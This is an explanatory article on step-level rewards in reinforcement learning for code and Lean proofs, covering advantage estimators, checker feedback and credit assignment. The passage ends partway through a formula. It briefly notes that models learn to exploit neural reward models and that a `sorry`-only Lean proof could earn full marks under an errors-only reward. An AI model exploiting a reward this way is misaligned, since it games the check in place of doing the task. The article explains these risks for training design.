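# Step-level rewards from code execution and proof checking in reinforcement learning for reasoning

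## Background: rewards, advantages and machine checkers

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own output. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure grades them, and an update makes the tokens (short words or pieces of words) of good responses more likely and those of bad ones less likely. A verifier, a program that checks correctness by fixed rules, can grade code and formal proofs. For example, a test runner executes code, and a proof assistant such as Lean checks proofs. Training usually uses one number per response, 1 if everything passes and 0 otherwise. But compilers, interpreters and proof assistants produce much more information, often including where something went wrong. Step-level rewards are an attempt to use that information in training.

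Suppose a model is asked for a function to merge overlapping intervals and answers with twenty lines of Python, roughly 200 tokens. The function sorts the intervals, walks through them, and extends the last interval it kept whenever the next one overlaps it. But line 12 sets the end of the kept interval to the end of the new one, instead of the larger of the two. Most tests pass because this bug only matters when one interval lies inside another. Given [1, 10] and [2, 3], the function returns [1, 3] instead of [1, 10]. That test fails, so the whole program scores 0, and training puts the same negative weight on all 200 tokens, including the correct sorting on line 3 and the correct return statement.

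### Generation as a sequence of choices

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) describes text generation in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus every token so far, and the action is the next token. The prefix is the part of the response generated so far. The interval program is therefore a sequence of about 200 choices, graded only after the last one.

An outcome reward is one score for the whole response. A step reward is a score for a single step, meaning a piece of the response that can be judged by itself, such as a line of code, an equation, or a command in a formal proof. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) formalize the difference in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. In conventional training, the entire response counts as one decision, which receives one reward and ends the episode. In agentic reinforcement learning, the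 model makes many decisions, and the reward function can score progress at each of them as well as completion of the task. It can be hard to define "correct" for a single step, since a step can be legal and still make no progress toward a solution.

Outcome rewards became standard partly because fixed rules take little compute and are harder to exploit than a trained grader. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says that the company DeepSeek-AI avoided neural reward models for reasoning, whether they scored answers or steps, because models learn to exploit them in large-scale training and because retraining them takes a lot of compute. Rule-based rewards were also effective on their own, raising DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

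DeepSeek-AI's objection applies to process reward models (PRMs), which are trained networks that predict a score for each step. It doesn't apply in the same way to step scores that come straight from an interpreter or a proof checker, because those scores don't depend on a trained network whose errors the model could exploit.

### The policy gradient

Nearly all of this work rests on one update rule, the policy gradient. For each token, compute the direction in which to move the model's parameters so that the token becomes more likely after its prefix. This direction is the token's score. Multiply it by a number for how well things went, then add up over all tokens and responses:

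$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives the token. The expectation is over responses sampled from the model. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better a step or a response did than expected. A token becomes more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes one factor as a direction and the other, the advantage, as an answer to "how good was it?"

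The probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of token log-probabilities. Only the model's own probabilities depend on $\theta$, so the formula contains no derivative of the reward. A test runner can therefore supply the reward without anyone having to differentiate through a Python interpreter.

The simplest choice for $A_t$ is the raw reward. This gives the right gradient on average, but the estimate from any single batch is very noisy, especially when most rewards are 0. Practical methods therefore subtract the expected reward, called a baseline. This doesn't change the average gradient as long as the baseline depends only on the prefix. For a given prefix, the subtracted term averages to the baseline times the gradient of the sum of all next-token probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero.

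### Four ways to get a baseline

The estimator is the rule that turns sampled responses and their rewards into a weight on each token. Common estimators differ mostly in how they obtain the baseline.

REINFORCE, the oldest of these methods, needs only the reward, though most versions subtract a baseline, which is some average of past or current rewards. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) observe in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* that, without a baseline, REINFORCE ignores wrong responses under 0/1 rewards because their weight is 0. The model would then learn nothing from the buggy interval program.

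REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with a baseline, the mean reward of the others. The gradient estimate stays unbiased because the baseline excludes the response's own reward.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also samples a group, but it subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation. For $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

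$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) usually trains a second network, the critic, to predict the value of each prefix, meaning the reward still to come if the current model continues from there. If the only reward is a 0/1 outcome reward, the value is the probability of success. In the simplest version, the weight on a token is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point, so it can vary from token to token. Suppose the critic predicts 0.6 for the interval program up to the end of line 11 and 0.1 once the faulty line 12 is included. The program fails, so the first token of line 12 gets −0.6 and the lines after it get −0.1, which puts the larger penalty where the error begins, as one would want. However, the critic is another large model to hold in memory, and Lambert notes that research has not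 established best practices for learning a value function from a language model.

PPO also limits the size of each update. It divides a token's current probability by its probability at sampling time, and once this ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, it removes the incentive to move it further away. This is called clipping, and GRPO uses it too. The examples here omit clipping because they use each batch for a single update, where the ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. They also omit the penalty that many implementations add for drifting too far from a reference model.

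### One success in four

Let the model write four programs for the interval prompt, of which one passes all tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The successful program lies 0.75 above the mean and each failed one 0.25 below it. The variance is (0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625) / 4 = 0.1875, which makes the standard deviation 0.433. So GRPO gives the successful program an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73 and each failed program −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. (That is the population standard deviation. Software that divides by three in place of four gets 0.5 for it, and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5.)

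| Estimator | Baseline | Weight in the successful program | Weight in each failed program | Same for all tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, plain | none | 1 | 0 | yes |
| RLOO | mean of the other three | 1 | −0.33 | yes |
| GRPO | group mean, then division by the standard deviation | 1.73 | −0.58 | yes |
| PPO with a critic | predicted value of the prefix | 1 minus the prediction | 0 minus the prediction | no |

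GRPO assigns the −0.58 advantage to every token of a failed program. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) says that most methods that train on verifiable rewards use such uniform assignment, and argues that it makes it harder to work out which choices led to the result, a problem called credit assignment.

These methods can still find line 12. Suppose all four programs open with the same three lines. Those lines get 1.73 once and −0.58 three times, which adds up to zero. (This is exact only if the implementation doesn't also divide each response's contribution by its length, as many do.) Whatever the responses share cancels out, so the net update applies to the places where they differ. Over enough samples, programs with the correct line 12 will pass more often than programs without it, so training will reinforce that line. This takes many samples, though, because the four programs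 probably differ in dozens of other places too.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation also changes how strongly each prompt affects the update. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that RLOO and GRPO push in the same direction, from the average failed response towards the average successful one, and differ only in the size of the push. If the group's success rate is $p$, the push is proportional to $p(1-p)$ under RLOO and to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ under GRPO. Under RLOO, a prompt the model solves once in sixteen attempts gets about 23% of the push that a prompt solved half the time gets, compared with about 48% under GRPO. Lambert presents this as a trade-off, because the division biases the update but dropping it means learning less from the rare success on a hard problem.

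Bereket and Leskovec found that the bias can make predictions much less accurate when models are trained to predict the probability of random yes-or-no outcomes. They measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. On synthetic data, the gap was 0.239 with GRPO and 0.002 with either RLOO or GRPO without the division. On real gene-perturbation experiments, it was 0.292 with GRPO and 0.036 without the division. Programs and proofs are not random in this way, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it shows that two estimators can produce quite different models from the same rewards.

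### When every response fails

If the fourth program also fails, all four rewards are 0, so their mean and every difference from the mean are 0. The standard deviation is 0 too, and implementations add a small constant to the denominator so that the division gives 0 instead of an error. All four advantages are then 0, and the rewards contribute no update. The same is true with RLOO, and for groups in which every response succeeds.

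Every response sampled for a hard problem often fails. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used sixteen responses per question. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, all sixteen responses will fail about 85% of the time.

A common remedy is to keep sampling. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, discards prompts whose responses all succeed or all fail and draws more until the batch is full. It reports the same performance sooner. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) objects that such comparisons usually count learning steps, when the sampling steps can be several times as many. The paper also works out the bill. If $p$ is the model's true success rate on a prompt, the expected number of responses needed to see both a success and a failure is

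$$\mathbb{E}[N] = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

Getting a signal takes 3 responses at a success rate of 50%, about 10 at 10%, and about 100 at 1%. The problems a model has most to learn from therefore require the most responses.

One failed program may have a single wrong line while another crashes at the start, but both get an outcome reward of 0. An estimator that used this difference could get a training signal from groups in which every response fails, which GRPO can't do. This is probably the best reason to care about step rewards.

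### What a test runner returns

A test runner takes a program and a set of test cases, usually inputs paired with expected outputs. It runs the program on each input and compares the output with the expected one. Training code then typically reduces the test results to a 0 or a 1.

A checker's report can contain more detail than pass or fail. When a Python program crashes, the interpreter prints the type of error (such as an index out of range or a division by zero), the line where execution stopped, and the chain of function calls leading to it. When the program runs but gives a wrong answer, testing tools can print the actual and expected values side by side. A compiler reports errors by line and column before the program runs. A debugger or tracing tool can also record the value of every variable after every line. A timeout may show only that the program took too long.

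The position of an execution error may not be the position of the mistake. The interval program doesn't crash. The report contains the failed input, the expected output [1, 10], the actual output [1, 3], and the position of the failed comparison, which is in the test rather than the program. It doesn't mention line 12. A trace of the variables would show the end of the kept interval dropping from 10 to 3 on that line, but not that the drop was wrong.

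### What Lean returns

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people write mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. As Kim and Yun (2026) describe in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, the theorem starts out as a goal, and the proof is a sequence of tactics, commands that either close a goal or replace it with others. In a stage called elaboration, Lean interprets each tactic, matches it against library lemmas, and records the proof states and any errors. A small core program, the kernel, then checks the finished proof.

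Lean's read-eval-print loop lets other software send code to Lean and read the replies. The Lean page on the tool gives a toy task, which is to produce a natural number. The first reply lists one open goal, a natural number. The tactic `apply Int.natAbs` says that this number will be the absolute value of some integer, so the goal changes to producing an integer. The tactic `exact -37` supplies one, and the list of goals is then empty. Software that trains a model can read this list after every tactic.

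Error reports include the error's position. In another example from the same page, the proof is the term `rfl`, which works when both sides of an equation compute to the same thing. The reply gives the severity (error), the line, the start and end columns, and the error message, which reports a type mismatch because `rfl` here proves f = f but the statement to be proved was f = 2.

The Lean language reference lists three message severities: information, warning and error. The keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and Lean accepts it with a warning, so a reward based only on errors would give full marks to a proof containing only `sorry`.

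A raw error message can contain even more information. *OProver* (2026) describes a theorem-proving system that feeds Lean's messages back to the model as plain text for its next attempt, and it includes a sample. One error in the sample is a natural number where Lean expected a real one. Another is a failure of `linarith`, a tactic that looks for contradictions among linear inequalities, and the message lists the inequalities it had, x ≤ y and y ≤ 0. Both hold when x and y are zero, so the message shows why the tactic failed as well as where.

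Lean's messages give more information about individual steps than a test report, which does not confirm that any single line of Python is sound. Kim and Yun point out that a tactic absent from the error log has passed Lean's rules and is locally sound, even if the whole proof fails.

This leaves two questions. What can we learn from a checker about a single step, and which estimator can use that information? The second is easy to overlook. Even if a checker identifies line 12 as the error with certainty, an estimator that gives all 200 tokens the same weight can't use that information.

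## What it means for a step to be correct

Researchers call a step "correct" in at least five senses, and what a checker can show about the step depends on which sense is meant. The name of the usual tool, "process reward model", is also ambiguous. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some people use it for a model that predicts whether each step is right, and others for one that predicts whether the response will end up right. A four-line function shows how much the judgment of a step can change with the definition.

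```python
def median(xs):
    n = len(xs)
    s = sorted(xs)
    m = s[n//2]
    return m
```

The function should return the median of a list of numbers. Line 3 takes the middle element of the sorted list, which is correct when the length is odd. When the length is even, the median is the average of the two middle elements. The function should therefore return 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4], but it returns 3. Line 3 gets most of the blame under only two of the five meanings of correctness, even though it seems the obvious source of the error.

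| Meaning | Question about the step | Where the median function goes wrong | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local validity | Does it run or type-check? | nowhere | the run that training does anyway |
| Agreement with a reference run | Do the variables match those of a correct program? | line 3 | a correct solution and a second run |
| Recoverability | Can the response still end correctly? | line 4 | several completions per prefix |
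| Progress | Did the probability of success rise or fall? | line 3 (−0.6) and line 4 (−0.3) | many completions per prefix, or a trained predictor |
| Steps remaining | How far is it to a correct finish? | line 4 | finished solutions to count from, or a trained predictor |

### Local validity

A step is locally valid if the checker accepts it where it stands. For Python this means that the line runs without an error, and for Lean that the tactic elaborates. All four lines of the median function pass on any non-empty list of numbers. (On an empty list line 3 crashes, but an empty list has no median anyway.)

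This meaning takes the least extra computation to check, because training already runs the code or checks the proof to get the outcome reward. Kim and Yun give Lean 15 seconds for each proof attempt and describe the extra work of scoring every tactic as negligible. The verdicts are also as reliable as the checker.

Code execution and proof checking cover little of what makes a step correct. A line of Python can run without error and still compute the wrong thing. Lean's acceptance of a tactic guarantees that proving the goals it leaves would also prove the goal it started from, but the remaining goals may be impossible to prove. For example, the tactic `exfalso` replaces the current goal with `False`, which helps only if the hypotheses contradict each other. Kim and Yun show a failed proof that took an unproductive route well before Lean reported its first error, at a closing tactic.

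A valid step can also be useless. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions to maths problems. Their instructions separated "neutral" steps, which are correct and reasonable, from "positive" ones, which also bring the solution closer. In an early phase, when solutions were built one labelled step at a time, they often got stuck in endless runs of neutral steps. The labelling instructions in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) similarly require separate scores for mathematical validity, consistency with earlier steps and usefulness. Rewarding validity alone would encourage a model to pad its solutions with true statements.

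A solution can also have valid steps and a wrong final answer. In an experiment in *The Critical Horizon* (2026), eight solutions (16% of the sample) ended in a wrong answer even though a step check had rated at least 80% of their steps correct. For six of them, it had rated every step correct. The check tested whether the intermediate calculations were consistent, so it missed mistakes in setting up the problem and in reading off the final answer.

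### Agreement with a reference run

If a correct solution is available, one can run it and the faulty program on the same input and compare their variables line by line. On [1, 2, 3, 4], both have n = 4 and the same sorted list. They first differ at line 3, where the correct solution has m = 2.5 and the faulty program has m = 3.

This comparison requires a correct solution, a second run and a way to match up the two programs. Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, train on such comparisons, using a language model to locate the first difference, and report that this adds 18% to the running time. The input also has to expose the fault, which [1, 2, 3] and [2, 2, 2, 2] do not, because both programs return the same number on them.

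The result also depends on the choice of reference. The comparison above assumes a reference that does the averaging on line 3. An equally correct program could keep `m = s[n//2]` and end with `return (s[(n-1)//2] + m) / 2`. With that program as the reference, m is 3 in both runs, and they first differ at the return. A program that finds the median without sorting has no value to compare with s. Kumar and colleagues treat programs whose structure differs too much from the reference as violations. They acknowledge that this can exclude correct solutions, but say this appears to be rare in their setting.

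The comparison is much less useful after the first difference. Line 4 returns the wrong number only because line 3 produced it. The same difficulty arises in judging written mathematics. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as an error if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from what came before, and points out that the correctness of steps after an error is ill-defined. It therefore labels prefixes instead of single steps. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix does too. Lightman and colleagues likewise stopped labelling at the first incorrect step.

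This definition is hard to apply to code, because a line such as `m = s[n//2]` has no conclusion that could be false. When n is even, the line is wrong if m is meant to be the median, but right if m is meant to be the upper of the two middle elements. A reader can't tell from the program which is meant until the function returns m.

### Recoverability

A prefix is recoverable if some continuation makes the whole response correct. The median function is recoverable up to and including line 3, because the next line could be `if n % 2 == 0: m = (s[n//2 - 1] + m) / 2`. After `return m` it is too late, so under this meaning the fault lies in line 4. (This assumes that the response ends with the function. In Python, a model could define `median` again further down, and the new version would replace the old one.)

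Most programmers would say the mistake was on line 3, but judged by recoverability it was on line 4. In a long program the delay can be much greater, since a later line can overwrite almost any wrong value until the function returns.

Researchers can't try every continuation of a prefix, so they sample some. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, count a prefix as correct if any of up to 20 completions passes all the tests, and they use binary search to find the line where this stops being true. Binary search is valid because every completion of a long prefix also completes the shorter ones, so if a prefix has no correct completion, no extension of it has one either. For a twenty-line program, the search tests at most five prefixes, but this can still require generating and running 100 extra programs.

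Sampling also makes the label depend on chance. Suppose the model repairs the median function in 30% of its completions from line 3. Four completions will all fail with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%, and line 3 will then be labeled as the error even though the model can sometimes recover from it. With 20 completions, this happens less than once in a thousand times.

The label also depends on which model completes the solution. *SCAN* (2025) objects that such labels measure the completing model's potential to reach the right answer rather than the step's correctness. A weak model can fail to complete a good prefix, and a strong one can reach the right answer despite a bad prefix. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) includes a prompt aimed at the second case, which presents the step with a completion and asks whether the completion had to correct a fundamental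 flaw in the step. Line 3 might well fail that test, since the repair overwrites m.

### Progress

Recoverability is a yes-or-no matter, and it treats a prefix that the model almost always finishes correctly the same as one that it finishes correctly once in a hundred attempts. Progress is the change in the probability of success:

$$\text{progress}_t = V(\text{prefix}_t) - V(\text{prefix}_{t-1})$$

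Here $V$ is the value of the prefix, in this case its probability of success. Suppose it is 0.8 before the model writes any of the median function, 0.9 after the first two lines, 0.3 after line 3 and 0 at the end. Line 3 lowers it so much because a model that has just written `m = s[n//2]` will usually then return `m`. Progress is +0.1 for the first two lines together, −0.6 for line 3 and −0.3 for line 4. These add up to −0.8, which is the final outcome minus the starting probability.

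This seems closest to what a programmer would say. Line 3 gets most of the blame, and line 4 gets some because it was the last chance to repair the error. But the numbers depend on the model as much as on the program. If training taught the model to add the averaging step whenever it had written line 3, the 0.3 would rise towards 1 and the penalty on line 3 would mostly disappear, even though the line hadn't changed.

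In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) argue for rewarding a step by how much it changes the probability of reaching a correct answer, rather than by the probability after the step. They call this change progress and measure it under a separate model. In their example, one step lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.55 and another raises it from 0.30 to 0.50. Ranking by probability favours the first step, even though it did harm. Ranking by progress favours the second, which scores +0.20 against −0.05.

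They also argue against scoring steps by mathematical correctness, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find the answer. This is plausible for informal maths, where a model can notice a mistake and start again, but less convincing for Lean, where a single failed tactic normally makes the whole proof fail.

Measuring progress by sampling takes many tokens. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, cut each response at five points and sampled four continuations from each point. These continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. This is about what one would expect if continuations average half the length of a full response, since the twenty sampled for each training response would then contain as many tokens as ten full responses. With one continuation per cut, the share was still 70%.

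Even then the estimates are rough. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) warns against treating the share of successful continuations as the true probability, since repeating the procedure could give a different count. With four continuations per prefix, the standard error on the change from 0.8 to 0.9 is 0.25, so the +0.1 for the first two lines would be indistinguishable from sampling noise. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 100 continuations per prefix. The −0.6 for line 3 is much easier to detect.

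### Steps remaining

Another measure is the number of steps a correct response still needs. For the median function, this number is one at every point before the return on line 4. At the start, a single long line could sort the list and average the middle elements, and after line 3, `return (s[(n-1)//2] + m) / 2` would complete the function correctly. After line 4, no correct finish is possible. This measure therefore gives the first two lines no credit and line 3 no blame, mainly because a line of Python can be any length.

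Counting steps makes more sense in Lean, where the tactic is a more natural unit. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, builds this count into its reward by giving −1 for every tactic (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*).

Lean doesn't report how many tactics a proof still needs, so this number has to be estimated. *LeanProgress* (George, Huang and colleagues, 2025) searched for proofs, kept the shortest one found for each theorem, and labelled every proof state along it with the number of tactics left. A model trained on these labels was off by 3.15 steps on average, or by 5.08 when given only the current state and not the tactics so far. The labels may be too high, because the search may have missed a shorter proof. They also come only from successful proofs, so states from which no proof is possible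 are never labelled.

The number of open goals, which Lean does report, is a stand-in that takes much less compute. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) tested a reward based on how each tactic changed that number, and this reward did slightly worse than a plain reward for success or failure. One likely problem is that splitting "A and B" into two goals raises the count, even when splitting is the right move.

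### Training on one meaning and testing on another

These differences affect models trained on step labels. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained process reward models on labels from different sources and tested whether the models could find the first error in a solution. They scored each model by F1, here the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on flawless ones.

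Labels from sampled completions, which measure whether a model can still reach the answer, gave a score of 40.1. Labels from a language model asked to judge each step gave 46.5 on the same solutions. Human labels gave 56.5 with less than a third as many examples, but they came from a different set of solutions, so their score is not fully comparable with the other two. The researchers' explanation is that a model can reach a right answer from a wrong step and a wrong answer from a right one.

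The order reversed on another task, in which the reward models had to pick the best of eight responses, judged by the final answer. The model trained on sampled completions averaged 65.9%, against 65.3% for the one trained on the language model's labels and 64.9% for the one trained on human labels. The gaps are small, and a simple majority vote did better than all three at 66.2%. Still, the direction makes sense, because picking a response that ends correctly requires predicting success, which is what the labels from sampled completions measured. Finding the line to penalize is a different task, and a good score on either task is weak evidence about the other.

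## Finding the faulty line by running the code

Looking for a faulty line takes the least computation when it reuses the test run that produces the outcome reward. Some methods use that run only to make the reward more fine-grained, while others also identify which tokens caused the failure.

### Grades for the whole program

Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the usual 0 and 1 with four levels:

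$$R = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{all tests pass} \\ -0.3 & \text{some test fails} \\ -0.6 & \text{the program crashes} \\ -1 & \text{the program does not compile} \end{cases}$$

PPOCoder adds two scores to its reward for resemblance to a correct solution. One compares the grammatical structure of the code, and the other compares the flow of data between variables. The total reward can take more values than an outcome reward of 0 or 1, but it is given only at the program's last token, so it doesn't identify which line is faulty.

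With these levels, a group in which every program fails can still produce an update. Suppose two of four programs give wrong answers, one crashes and one doesn't compile. The rewards are −0.3, −0.3, −0.6 and −1, with a mean of −0.55. PPOCoder uses PPO with a critic, but GRPO would turn these rewards into advantages of about +0.87, +0.87, −0.17 and −1.57. The update then reinforces every token of the two wrong programs, including their bugs. That may help early in training, when many programs don't compile, but it does little for the interval function, which already runs.

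Current models may have little to gain from the lower levels. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared five whole-program rewards under GRPO. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Coder for code that merely parses raised its score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, from 88.4% to 89.6%, or about two problems. A reward based on running the code instead raised the score to 91.5%. For the other three models, the researchers judged a static checker, which inspects code without running it, to be the better source of reward overall.

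### The share of tests passed

A more common refinement is to use the share of tests passed as the reward. The interval program might then score 0.9 instead of 0. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (May 2026), Li, Liu and colleagues tested whether this improves the final model. They trained three models on 3,521 problems, with 16 programs per problem and 768 updates, changing only the reward within each comparison. The table gives their results on held-out problems. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled program passes all tests, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of sixteen does.

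| Model and estimator | Pass@1, 0/1 reward | Pass@1, share of tests | Pass@16, 0/1 reward | Pass@16, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With GRPO, the DeepSeek model at first learned faster from the pass rate than from the 0/1 reward, but this advantage disappeared, and pass@16 ended about two points lower in all four comparisons. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, and neither did switching to the 0/1 reward after a third of the training.

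The pass rate produced many distinct rewards, so Li and colleagues looked at the direction of the updates. They took 392 problems on which all sixteen programs had failed, applied one small update, and measured whether a known correct program became more likely. Its probability hardly changed.

One of their examples shows why. The task is to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12345. One program multiplies everything into one enormous integer, then divides by each element. It passes 84% of the tests before it runs out of time. Another program's approach is closer to the correct solution, but it has a logical error and passes none. A reward based on the pass rate therefore favors the first program, even though its approach is a dead end and the second program needs only a small fix.

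In 57% of the 392 groups, at least one program judged to be a dead end had a positive advantage while another judged easy to fix had a negative one. A language model made these judgments by comparing each program with one correct solution. The true figure may be lower, because any program with a different core algorithm counted as a dead end, even though some of those algorithms would work.

Other results are more favourable to the pass rate. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports a score of 61.0 on the benchmark LiveCodeBench with the pass rate as the reward and 59.2 with the 0/1 reward. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the plain pass rate can do worse than a 0/1 reward, but they attribute this to an excess of easy tests and propose a correction. For 53% of the problems in one training collection, more than 90% of the tests were each already passed by over 80% of the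 model's programs.

Suppose a problem has nine easy tests and a hard one. A program that passes only the nine easy tests scores 0.9, while one that passes the hard test and seven easy ones scores 0.8. The correction, called VeRPO, gives test $j$ the weight

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha \rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j) + \delta}$$

where $\rho_j$ is the share of sampled programs that pass the test, $\hat N(\rho_j)$ is roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate, $\alpha$ sets how much extra weight hard tests get, and $\delta$ is a small constant that keeps the division stable. If the nine easy tests have similar pass rates, the division alone makes them count about as much as one test together. The first program then scores about 1 and the second about 1.8.

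VeRPO also adds the 0/1 outcome reward, and Wang and colleagues report gains of up to 8.83 points in pass@1 over the methods they compared it with. The outcome reward may account for much of this, since Li and colleagues saw no gain from weighting by difficulty without it. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than fifty papers, likewise recommends test results as the main reward for code generation, with intermediate scores only as a supplement.

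### The line in the error message

A Python crash usually comes with a line number. In *RLTF*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) sorted errors by how much they trusted the reported line, then used the line number to decide where to apply a penalty of −0.3.

| Where the penalty goes | Errors |
|---|---|
| The reported line | wrong index, type, value or key; undefined name; failed import; division by zero; most syntax errors |
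| The whole program | timeout; runaway recursion; code cut off at the length limit |
| Nowhere | wrong indentation; unclosed triple quotes |

A penalty on a ten-token line would count for little beside penalties on whole programs, so Liu and colleagues multiply it by the program's length divided by the line's length. In a 200-token program, a penalty of −0.3 becomes −6 on each of the line's ten tokens. The total is −60, the same as −0.3 on all 200 tokens. The method also keeps PPOCoder-style reward levels and a pass-rate reward for the whole program.

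The measured benefit was small. On APPS, a benchmark with 5,000 test problems, adding the line penalty raised the pass@1 of a 770-million-parameter model from 1.37% to 1.41%, equivalent to two more problems. With 1,000 attempts per problem, the share solved rose from 18.3% to 19.3%. When the whole method was tested on a larger model, programs crashed less often but gave wrong answers more often, since many that no longer crashed still failed a test. Liu and colleagues conclude that the method helps less with semantic errors.

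The reported line can also be correct. If a loop doesn't increase `count`, the program crashes later, at `total / count`, and the correct division gets the penalty. The interval program never crashes, so it gets no line penalty.

### Lines that never ran

*StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives zero weight to tokens that the tests never execute, because skipped code can't have affected the result. In one of the paper's examples, only 75% of a program runs on a test input because some of its branches are never entered.

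StepCoder combines this masking with a curriculum. The model is first given most of a correct solution and writes only the end, then has to write more as it improves. On APPS+, a cleaned version of APPS, the full method solved 36.1% of problems. It solved 35.5% without masking and 34.6% without the curriculum, while ordinary PPO solved 31.7%. Masking therefore added 2.9 points to ordinary PPO, but only 0.6 when the curriculum was already in use.

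Masking excludes only lines that didn't run, so it removes nothing from the median function, where all four lines run on every non-empty list. A related technique counts the failing and passing tests that execute each line and flags lines that run mostly in failing tests. This doesn't help with the median function, since every test executes every line. It would give weak evidence in the interval program, where line 12 runs in the failing test but also in every passing test with overlapping intervals.

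*Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026) evaluates this technique for repairing programs and reports that the most important factor was which failures the available tests could reveal. A training method that relies on test runs also depends on this. For example, if no test puts one interval inside another, the interval program passes and line 12 gets a reward.

### Comparing the run with a correct one

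A program that runs to the end but returns the wrong answer reports no error line and often skips no code. Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment (EGCA), which Kumar and colleagues published in March 2026, is designed for this case. It compares the program's variables with those of a correct solution.

Before sampling, a language model reads the correct solution and lists structural constraints, such as which data structures are allowed. The prompt includes this list so that the sampled programs resemble the correct solution closely enough to compare with it. EGCA then puts each program into one of four classes, which it checks in the order shown.

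| Class | Condition | Share of samples | Tokens that get the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | compile error or crash | about 8% | the reported location |
| Constraint | breaks a constraint, or its structure differs too much from the reference | about 12% | all |
| Correct | passes all tests | about 45% | all |
| Logic | everything else | about 35% | the earliest difference from the reference run |

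For a program in the logic class, EGCA takes the first failing test input and runs both programs on it. It divides the run into blocks, about twelve on average, and records the variables after each one. If $S_k$ is the state of the program after block $k$ and $S_k^{\text{ref}}$ is the state of the reference, the blame goes to block

$$k^* = \min\{k : S_k \neq S_k^{\text{ref}}\}$$

Simply comparing variables isn't enough to find this block, because two programs can arrange the same computation differently. Instead, the language model that listed the constraints, which Kumar and colleagues call the debugger, reads both runs and picks the block. In their example, the function should return the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence but compares elements with `>=` instead of `>`. Given [1, 3, 3, 5], it returns 4 instead of 3. The runs first differ when the program compares the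 two 3s, so the debugger identifies that comparison as the fault.

The advantage $A_i$ of program $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean reward. For a program in the logic class, token $t$ gets

$$a_{i,t} = \begin{cases} A_i / |\mathcal{T}_{k^*}| & \text{if } t \text{ is in the blamed span} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

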